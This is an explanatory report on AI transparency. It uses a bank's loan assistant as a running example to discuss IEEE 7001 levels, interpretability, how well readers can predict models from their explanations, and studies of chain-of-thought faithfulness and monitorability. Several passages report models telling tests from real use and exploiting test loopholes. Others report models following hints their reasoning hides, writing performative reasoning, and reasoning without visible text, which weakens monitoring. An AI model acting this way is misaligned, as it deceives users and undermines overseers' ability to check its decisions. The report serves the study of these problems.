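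AI tests also reveal less than drug trials do, because a model, unlike a tablet, may behave differently when it is being tested. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This is a good reason for experts to look inside a model as well as test it. It is also a reason to doubt that AI testing can justify the kind of trust people place in medicines.

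Liability is another condition. A company that sells a harmful drug can face claims from patients, and a doctor can lose their licence to practise. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, a 2021 study, points out that licensing lets patients choose a reliable doctor who is responsible for errors. Many countries had no comparable standards for medical AI at the time. With the loan assistant, the fault might lie with the developer, the bank or the officer, and the applicant has little of the evidence needed to find out which. New EU product liability rules that cover software were due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They deal with injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan.

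A medicine also has the same composition in the packet as it had in the trial, while a language model may change after testing. The developer can update it, and the bank can give it new instructions or connect it to new data. The bank could solve part of this problem by keeping one version and testing again before every change. Anticipating everything that people might ask a general-purpose model to do would be harder.

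The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* contrasts the flight recorders on jets, which help investigators learn why an accident happened, with the simple recorders on some driverless cars. Companies often shared the data from these cars voluntarily, but it showed only what went wrong, not why.

By these standards, frontier AI in 2026 only partly met the conditions for delegated trust. Even if it had met them all, the comparison with medicines would leave out the refused applicant, who may want to contest the decision, because a medicine makes no such decision about a patient. Patients also get more than a regulator's assurance, because the leaflet in the packet explains what the medicine is for, how much to take and when to call a doctor.

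### How little do developers understand?

The argument that only experts need to understand a system holds only if some experts do, or at least could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes models' behaviour and new capabilities as often difficult to predict "even for developers". According to the report, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. These developers were unsure what their models could do, which is arguably an easier question than why a model behaves as it does.

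Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote in October 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). There is no agreed way to measure this, so the figure is best read as "almost nothing".

Hilton was responding to Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, who is much more optimistic. Cammarata argues that researchers have misread individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. One neuron in an early image-recognition model seemed incoherent because it responded to both cars and cats, but he now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's view that most neurons are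 readable.

Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself rule out a hidden aim in some combination of neurons. So the argument that users needn't understand the system because experts do relies on an understanding that safety researchers still hope to achieve. Users have no chance of understanding internals that the developers don't understand, but they rarely need to. The loan officer could learn from a record of past mistakes that the assistant is bad at judging self-employed applicants, even if nobody knew why.

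### Different kinds of understanding for different people

Much of the conflict disappears if different people need different kinds of understanding. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, lists poor explanations for users and affected people and poor transparency for experts as separate risks.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, develops this idea in more detail. It was published in March 2022 as the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE Standards Association, 2022) and covers both robots and software such as chatbots. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the thinking behind the draft standard. They define transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.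 They also distinguish five groups of people, which the last column of this table applies to the bank.

| Group | What they need to understand | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What the system is doing and why | Why it advised a refusal, and when not to rely on it |
| The public and bystanders | That it is a machine, and what data it collects | That an AI system helped to assess the application |
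| Safety certifiers | How the maker designed and tested it | Test results and details of the training data |
| Accident investigators | What led up to a failure | Which files it opened and what it advised |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The investigators' findings and how the company manages risk | The bank's ethical risk assessment and audit records |

The standard rates transparency for each group on an independent scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a system could score high for investigators and 0 for users. The needs also depend on the system. For an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, Winfield and colleagues ask for a manual and an interactive guide for users, and a log of its main decisions for accident investigators. They see no need for it to answer questions about its actions, because it does so few things.

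The groups are less separate in practice than in the table. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people took up different roles at different times. The loan officer, for example, becomes an investigator when a customer complains. The standard's group of non-expert users also includes both people who use a system every day and people who interact with it only briefly. This puts the loan officer, who needs to know when to rely on the assistant, in the same group as the applicant, who needs to know why the bank refused her. By contrast, *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes staff who use an AI system to make decisions from the people those decisions affect.

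### The refused loan on the IEEE scale

Schor and colleagues list the standard's levels for users. Here is what each could mean for the woman whose application the bank refused:

| Level | What the standard requires | What the applicant might get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | A form letter with no reasons |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios | A leaflet on what the assistant weighs, with sample cases |
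| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator with imaginary applicants |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A "why?" button that names the 48-month term |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation for a given situation | An answer to "what if I asked for 24 months?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Guidance that changes as she fills in the form and fits what she already knows |

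In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, the levels for users don't build on each other. A bank could offer the "why?" button without the leaflet, so a higher level doesn't guarantee that the applicant gets everything in the levels below it.

The standard's own credit-scoring example recommends levels 1 to 3 for loan applicants so that they can understand their assessment and seek redress if it is wrong or unfair. The question about a 24-month loan belongs to level 4, so this applicant could learn why the bank refused her but not what would change the result.

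Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or build such systems, showing each person one level and one example. Only four thought the level was appropriate without conditions. All 11 who saw the credit example found their level incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. A product manager in finance said applicants need to know what to do next, because otherwise the company is only justifying itself. A software engineer pointed out that someone malicious could comply by giving whichever true reason would offend most. The group was small, more than half worked in France, and the study didn't test whether applicants would have understood the explanations. Still, the product manager's objection seems to me to apply to any explanation that stops at level 3.

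A more serious gap is that the standard does not test whether explanations are true. Its definition of transparency requires honest information, but an assessor determines the level by checking whether a feature, such as the "why?" button, is present. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art for robots. A language model can now answer almost any "why?" or "what if?" question. When Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and explain its choices, it did better than they had expected, but they found no information on whether its explanations reflected the actual reasons. They also note that the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system specifies levels 1 to 4 for clinicians but does not address how anyone would know that an explanation is true.

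Winikoff and colleagues suggest a test in which an assessor looks for two cases where the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only features the cases share. Suppose the assistant refuses one applicant and approves another, though both asked for a 48-month term. If it explains the refusal only by the term, the explanation is at best incomplete. A certifier can run this test, but the applicant can't because she has no access to other people's applications.

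Level 5 may be further off. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews systems that adapt their own behaviour, using a different scale from 0 to 5. None of the working systems got past level 2 on that scale, at which a system recognises that its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Explanations that adapt to a person's needs are at higher levels and exist only as concepts and partial prototypes.

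### What would count as a failure?

Under the view that only experts need to understand a system, a released model is not transparent if no qualified person can establish whether it is deceptive. Frontier models in 2026 fail this standard, even when their explanations are clear to users. If experts could one day rule out deception, a bank's AI assistant would meet the standard even if the bank never gave applicants a reason for its decisions.

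If transparency requires that users understand the system, it fails when the applicant can't find out why the bank refused her, or when the officer can't tell which advice to distrust, even if experts have inspected the model and found no problems. But if the applicant gets a clear letter explaining the refusal and nobody has checked whether it is true, she can't tell whether transparency has failed. Users therefore still need experts, at least to check the explanations.

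The intermediate position is the most demanding of the three because neglecting any one group counts as a failure. It keeps the best premises of both arguments, since experts look for what users can't see and users get what they need to rely on a decision or contest it. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what each group needs. A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, though Winfield and colleagues warn that calling such a system compliant without giving its level for each group would be misleading. They leave the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment, which the company may carry out itself. In the Austrian credit case, a court had to establish that the woman needed to know more than the scoring firm had told her.

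## When people read a model's reasoning, do they understand what it did?

Researchers have tested whether people understand a model better after reading its reasoning, and the results are mostly discouraging. Readers may well feel better informed, though. A loan officer, for example, might read the reasoning behind an assistant's advice to refuse a loan and find a plain English text that seems to show how the assistant reached that advice.

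### Testing understanding by prediction

Researchers usually test whether readers understand a model by checking whether they can predict its outputs. This is called simulatability, though Lipton used the term for working through a model's calculations. An explanation tends to give away the output it explains, so *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether readers can predict the model's answers to different questions, which is called counterfactual simulatability. In the paper's example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say "yes" about penguins too. If it says "no", the explanation has given the reader a wrong picture of the model, even though both answers are correct.

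Real models fail in the same way. When questioned by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and accurate about Morocco, but it would have led a reader to predict the wrong answer to the pork belly question.

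The main score is called precision:

precision = predictions that match the model's answer ÷ changed questions for which the explanation supports a prediction

Suppose the bank's assistant refuses a 48-month loan and explains that it advises against any term longer than 36 months. The officer looks at ten altered versions of the application. Two ask for 24 months, and the officer can't predict the decision on those from the explanation, so they don't count. The other eight keep a term over 36 months but change the applicant's job, income or savings. The officer expects the assistant to refuse all eight, and it refuses six, so the precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

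If the assistant refuses three-quarters of all applicants, the officer could have matched that accuracy by always guessing "refuse". Later studies, such as the one by Mayne and colleagues, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the predictor sees the model's original answer both times, so any gain in accuracy should come from the explanation.

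An officer who got five of the eight right without the explanation and six with it improved from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues' score is this gain divided by the 37.5 points the officer could have gained, or a third.

Chen and colleagues paid people online to make such predictions about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, about 80% of the predictions that readers drew from an explanation were correct. Reasoning written before the answer was not clearly a better guide than a justification added afterwards, even though only the former could have influenced the answer.

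The test has some weaknesses. People disagree about what an explanation implies. After reading a model's comparison of monkey and human lifespans, some people thought they could tell how it would compare turtles with sharks, and others didn't. The test is also hard to apply when a model can reply in many ways. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a reader who learns that a news summary should include the key event can predict that it will mention the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, but not how it will be worded. The officer could likewise predict a refusal but not the wording of the letter.

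Still, predicting behaviour is close to what the officer needs to do at work, and testing it separates understanding from faithfulness. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights are a perfectly faithful account of the model, but a person can't predict its behaviour by reading them.

### Why a feeling of understanding is a poor guide

It would be much easier to ask people whether an explanation makes sense to them. Chen and colleagues did this too, and found a correlation of only 0.012 between the ratings and precision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The raters weren't just answering at random. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, so they agreed to some extent about which explanations were good, but those explanations were no better at helping people predict the model.

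Readers' confidence is a similarly misleading sign of how well they understand a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted the yes-or-no answers of a "robot", which was really GPT-4, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, that is around 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

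The effect of explanations varied around this average. They helped when they stated a rule that the next question depended on, but they also misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and reasonably but wrongly concluded that the robot would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. On questions that changed an assumption, for example by giving France a president instead of a king, people were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

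Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, which seemed to benefit from explanations far more than the volunteers did. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger model and about 30 for the weaker one, though the figures for models and people aren't strictly comparable because only the models could decline to guess. The AI judge's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, which is a reason for caution about studies that use language models in place of human readers, including the one by Mayne and colleagues.

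### Text that is easy to follow

A more basic problem is that reasoning text could be gibberish or skip the steps that matter. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) check for both in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They are mainly interested in whether someone reading a model's reasoning could catch it planning something harmful. But they assume that the first person to monitor the reasoning will be the user who asked the question, so their scores are relevant here.

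They rate each text from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text unaided, in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the model's answer without working out any difficult step alone. Their instructions to the rater include an example in which the model is asked for the long side of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, and correctly answers 5. The table describes some texts that might precede that answer.

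| Reasoning text | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and does the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Does the same in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| Announces that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches 5, rejects it, invents "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last text gets the top score because the reasoning that leads to 5 appears somewhere in it. Emmons and colleagues test whether a monitor could find the necessary reasoning, and they leave it to other tests to check whether the text agrees with the answer. A user who read the whole text would presumably be confused.

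The rater is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check it, the researchers damaged good texts, for example by putting them into code or deleting the most important step, and the scores fell as expected. They then had it rate five models from 2025 on difficult science, maths and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Coverage ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. But DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and the rater noted cases where Qwen3 seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess.

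Another model rated the reasoning text of these models as almost always readable, but no people took part in the main experiment. It also covered only questions that the models got right, because confused texts would have made it hard to separate readability from ability. That suits the researchers' purpose, but an officer would probably most want to read the reasoning behind a bad recommendation. Emmons and colleagues also say that they don't measure faithfulness, which they think nobody can yet measure directly. A text could score 4 on both scales and still describe a valid route to the answer that the model did not take.

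### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people directly in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They reasoned that someone who understands a piece of reasoning can tell which earlier steps a later step depends on. If the officer thinks the assistant raised an applicant's savings because of her irregular income, but it did so for some other reason, the officer has misread what happened.

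To find the real dependencies, they treat each sentence as a step. They choose a later sentence as the target, delete one earlier sentence, leave everything else in place, and have the model write the target again. If the new sentence means something different, the target depended on the deleted one. In symbols, if M is the model, q the question and s₁ to sₜ₋₁ the sentences before the target sₜ, then sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ when

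M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". The sentence immediately before the target doesn't count, because the model would simply write that sentence again. The researchers also switched off the randomness with which models normally choose their words, so that only the deletion could cause a change. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and they kept only the clear cases.

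One of their questions concerns a maths problem for children. James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the model has to find how many metres he runs in total. Part of the way through its reasoning, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to decide which of four earlier sentences it needed in order to write that:

- A, an opening remark that James is doing sprints
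- B, a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D, a remark about first understanding the components

The correct answer is C, although B is the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions the distance. Without C, the model starts writing about what it should find first. The model doesn't need B for the distance, because it can still see that in the original question.

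The researchers recruited 80 people through the research website Prolific. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Each answered the same 50 questions, for a total of 4,000 responses. The reasoning came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school maths problems that both could solve easily. As a hint, participants saw the beginning of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion.

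Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly on average, when guessing would have got 25%. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science or technology made no significant difference, and neither did education, how often people used AI, or how long they spent on a question. How well they expected to do didn't predict their scores either.

Relying on the majority's answer helps only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. The paper's abstract says the majority was right on 42% of these questions, but the results section says 40%. The results support 40%, or 10 of the 25 questions, and no whole number of questions gives 42%. Although 40% is better than chance would usually produce, it makes the majority's answer an unreliable guide.

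Some of the majority's mistakes are very natural. In a problem about glasses, where every second glass is cheaper, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the first words of the text, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers removed those words, the model stated the total without questioning it. Most people who answered thought the question depended on the calculation of the discounted price.

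People scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%, which is below chance). In Qwen3's text, the sentences that looked important were apparently less likely than the others to matter. It would be rash to apply the 29% to models other than these two, or to reasoning about loans.

### What deleting a sentence can show

A more basic objection is that removing one sentence may be a bad way to find out how a model uses its text, because it can miss sentences that matter. If two sentences both state the applicant's income, the model can still use one when the other is removed, so neither seems to have any influence. The same happens if the fact is also in the question, as with James's 60 metres.

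The deletion test can also exaggerate the importance of sentences that hardly matter. Suppose the model is 51% likely to write one sentence next and 49% likely to write another. With randomness switched off, it always writes the first. A deletion that shifts two percentage points to the second sentence changes the output completely, while a deletion that cuts the first sentence's probability from 95% to 55% changes nothing. The test also looks only at the next sentence, so it can't distinguish a change of plan from a sentence that moved two lines down. Levy and colleagues don't report that the deletions changed the model's final answers.

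They acknowledge that looking for a single direct dependency simplifies a complex web of dependencies. They claim only that understanding requires identifying such links and that people fail to do so. I think the result shows that readers can't reconstruct the process sentence by sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand the substance. A loan officer needs to know whether the debt ratio led to the refusal, but not which polite remark prompted a second check.

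A different method would meet part of this objection. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, delete nothing. They stop a model just before a step, let it finish in 50 different ways, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. Then they do the same from just after the step:

importance of a step = chance of the original answer after it − chance of the original answer before it

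In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two similar-looking remarks that it might have made a mistake. The first had no effect on its final answer. After the second, the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

Steps like the second are rare. In the texts of one small model, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chances by more than ten points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, and the best fell far short of the highest score the measurements allowed. Even models trained for the task struggled. When the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked highest were important. When it ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% were, compared with around 72% for a perfect reader. The readers were language models and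 the texts came from small models, so this doesn't replicate the experiment with people, but it reaches a similar conclusion without relying on deletion.

This method can also miss important steps, as Du and colleagues discuss. A step can be logically necessary and still score zero if the model was almost certain to write it anyway. Suppose the assistant always begins by dividing the applicant's debts by her income. Its advice may depend entirely on the result, but writing down such a predictable step doesn't change the odds. Someone who wants to know what the model relied on probably needs both deletion, which tests whether the model needs a step, and this method, which tests whether writing the step changed what the model was likely to do.

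### Does the text leave out what mattered?

Even a reader who understood all of a model's reasoning would be misled if the text left out the real reason for the answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as a statement that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the expert.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't show what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is the best-known test of this in models that reason before they answer. According to Du and colleagues' summary, such models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. Whether they mention it may also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6%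 of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reader who saw it acknowledge the harmful hints might easily conclude that it reports everything.

Planted hints may be artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions and looks for contradictions in the answers. A model might say "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, say "yes" again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test than others, but they weren't entirely faithful. Similarly, in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a model rarely mentioned the religion that had changed its decision.

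*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint tests are too harsh. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, so any account of it in words must leave things out. A text that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers let the models reason at greater length, the hint appeared much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the reasoning text even when the text never mentioned it.

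This seems right about models, but it helps users less. An applicant whose result depended on one sentence about her religion would take little comfort in learning that the text was only incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning text is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that reasoning text is useful for communication and monitoring. But they say that nobody should treat it as sufficient for understanding a model without further checks, and that anyone who relies on it for that purpose should report how faithful it is.

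*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes one such check: alter the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes to match. An engineer at the bank could change the debt ratio in the assistant's reasoning from 45% to 20% and let it continue. If it still advised a refusal for the same stated reason, the ratio probably didn't affect its advice.

A model's written reasoning can differ from its computation, which isn't surprising given how developers train reasoning models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes the typical method, in which the model writes a long text and an answer, and developers reward it largely for getting the answer right. They rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for its answers and format, but not directly for the content of its reasoning. This kind of training favours text that helps the model answer correctly, whether or not a reader would learn anything true from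 it.

### When the model doesn't need the text

A model's written reasoning is most likely to be informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. Similarly, a person who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate results, and anyone can inspect them. Emmons and colleagues chose difficult questions for this reason. They say that on an easy question, the text may be a justification unrelated to the real computation.

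There is good evidence that models often settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used internal signals from nine open models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two points often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after its answer was fixed. The signals are only an approximation and may miss some of what a model has worked out. In such cases, a reader who took the later paragraphs as a careful weighing of the evidence would be mistaken.

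Du and colleagues found something similar in a small model that judged 100 anecdotes in which, by general agreement, the author had behaved badly. When the prompt gave no hint about the verdict, 58% of the model's reasoning texts contained at least one step that changed where the reasoning was heading. When the prompt hinted that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the texts contained such a step. The rest of the reasoning made no measurable difference, even where it mentioned the hint.

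As models improve, they can do more without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, including the models' need to write out their reasoning. Some models can now solve fairly hard problems without doing so, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, adds that some of the properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

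Developers see the same trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, found that models get better at reasoning without text as their basic ability to predict text improves, so the researchers expect reasoning text to become less useful for monitoring. The problem therefore comes from progress in AI rather than one company's mistake. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra was reasoning less in visible text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

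Ordinary users who rely on a model's written reasoning may already be worse off than safety researchers. A researcher who worries about an elaborate plot can hope that the plot is too hard for a model to plan without written reasoning. Advising a loan officer to refuse a loan is easier, and a frontier model could very likely do it without writing anything first, so the reasoning the officer reads may have had little to do with the advice.

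### Summaries of the reasoning

Most users never see a model's raw reasoning, because the leading AI companies generally keep it private and show a summary written by a language model instead. Summaries are quicker to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites one small model whose reasoning on maths questions averaged over 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A loan officer with hundreds of applications will not read that much for each one.

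Some evidence also suggests that better presentation helps people follow the text. Felder and colleagues built a tool that divides the reasoning into phases, labels and summarises each one, and displays them as blocks or along a timeline. They tested it on 18 people, including some with no background in computing. With either display, participants described the model's approach more accurately than with the raw text, and found it less effort. These results show a better understanding of the text, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that the tool shows whether the text matches what the model did.

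The raw text of a model's reasoning may misrepresent the computation, and a summary may then misrepresent the raw text. Suppose the assistant's reasoning mentions the 48-month term once and returns five times to the applicant's address. A summary that gave only the term would be clear but misleading. Summaries are also likely to hide signs that might have made a reader suspicious, such as the guesses and contradictions that Emmons and colleagues' rater was able to notice only because it had the original.

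Secrecy about the raw text also limits outside research. Levy and colleagues couldn't test the reasoning of Claude or ChatGPT because they couldn't access it, and Emmons and colleagues had to exclude every model whose internal text they couldn't obtain. Much of what researchers know about reading reasoning text therefore comes from open models. Most people use closed models and read summaries, which these studies didn't examine.

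Felder and colleagues' tool links each summary to the passage it came from, so readers can compare the two. A bank that runs an open model could give its loan officers the same links. The officers could then catch a summary that left out the applicant's address, though someone would still have to run experiments to find out whether the address had affected the advice. If a bank buys its assistant from a company that releases only summaries, its officers can't even compare them with the original reasoning.

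## Do explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation can help a loan officer judge an AI assistant's advice even if she misunderstands how the assistant reached it. Levy and colleagues found that people mostly can't tell which steps in a reasoning text mattered. But the officer may still notice from the text that the assistant has mistaken the applicant's monthly income for her yearly income, which helps her decide whether to follow the advice. Researchers study such decisions by showing people a mixture of right and wrong answers from an AI system, with or without explanations, and recording which ones they accept.

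### Measuring reliance

People rely appropriately on a system when they accept its output if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting right output. Researchers usually measure over-reliance as a share of all the wrong answers. A related measure, false trust, is a share of the answers the user accepted:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

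false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Suppose the bank's assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The officer accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, but her false trust is only 12 ÷ 84, or about 14%. Now suppose only 50 of the 100 recommendations are right, and she still accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Her false trust rises to 30 ÷ 75, or 40%, although she is as good at spotting mistakes as before. False trust is useful for estimating how many bad decisions get through, but it is a poor way to compare people who worked with different systems.

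Over-reliance alone can also be a misleading measure, since an officer who rejected every answer would score zero. A helpful explanation should widen the gap between the share of right answers an officer accepts and the share of wrong ones. The officer in this example accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. If an explanation raised both shares by ten points, she would accept more answers but be no better at telling right from wrong.

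Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by the outcome. Two people submit identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One does and the other defaults. On the usual definition, an officer who followed the advice relied appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she follows the AI when it is more likely than she is to be right. This standard is fairer to her, but applying it requires knowing how accurate she and the AI are on similar cases. Refused loans make this harder, because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Most experiments avoid the problem by using questions with known answers, so their results apply only partly to lending.

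### More agreement, right or wrong

In early studies, people working with an AI that explained itself did better than people working alone. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, but the AI did better by itself, at 87%.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and ran a fairer test, with 1,626 people and AI systems of about the same accuracy. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument.

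On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, compared with 84% for the AI alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference (88%). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, a review might open with praise and end in disappointment. If the AI calls it positive and highlights the praise, a hurried reader may not read to the end.

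Better writing may not be enough to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for the logic questions with the help of a test-preparation book. These included plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and people still followed them.

In two of the three tasks, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the AI's wrong answers improved people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on this task, so they learned to discount its advice.

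### Reasoning text, summaries and arguments on both sides

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high school graduates. Each participant judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Four of the eight answers were correct, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

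The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
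|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The percentages for the first group fit 58 of 96 right answers accepted and 52 of 96 wrong ones, as if one person's data were missing. Its false trust was therefore 52 ÷ 110, or 47.3%. Accepting everything would have given 50%, so these participants were barely telling right from wrong. The group with the full reasoning text accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones, and 54 ÷ 129 is 41.9%. Its false trust was lower because it accepted more right answers, while it accepted wrong ones about as often as the first group. (The accuracy column doesn't quite match the others.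 The figures for summaries, for instance, imply 57.5%.)

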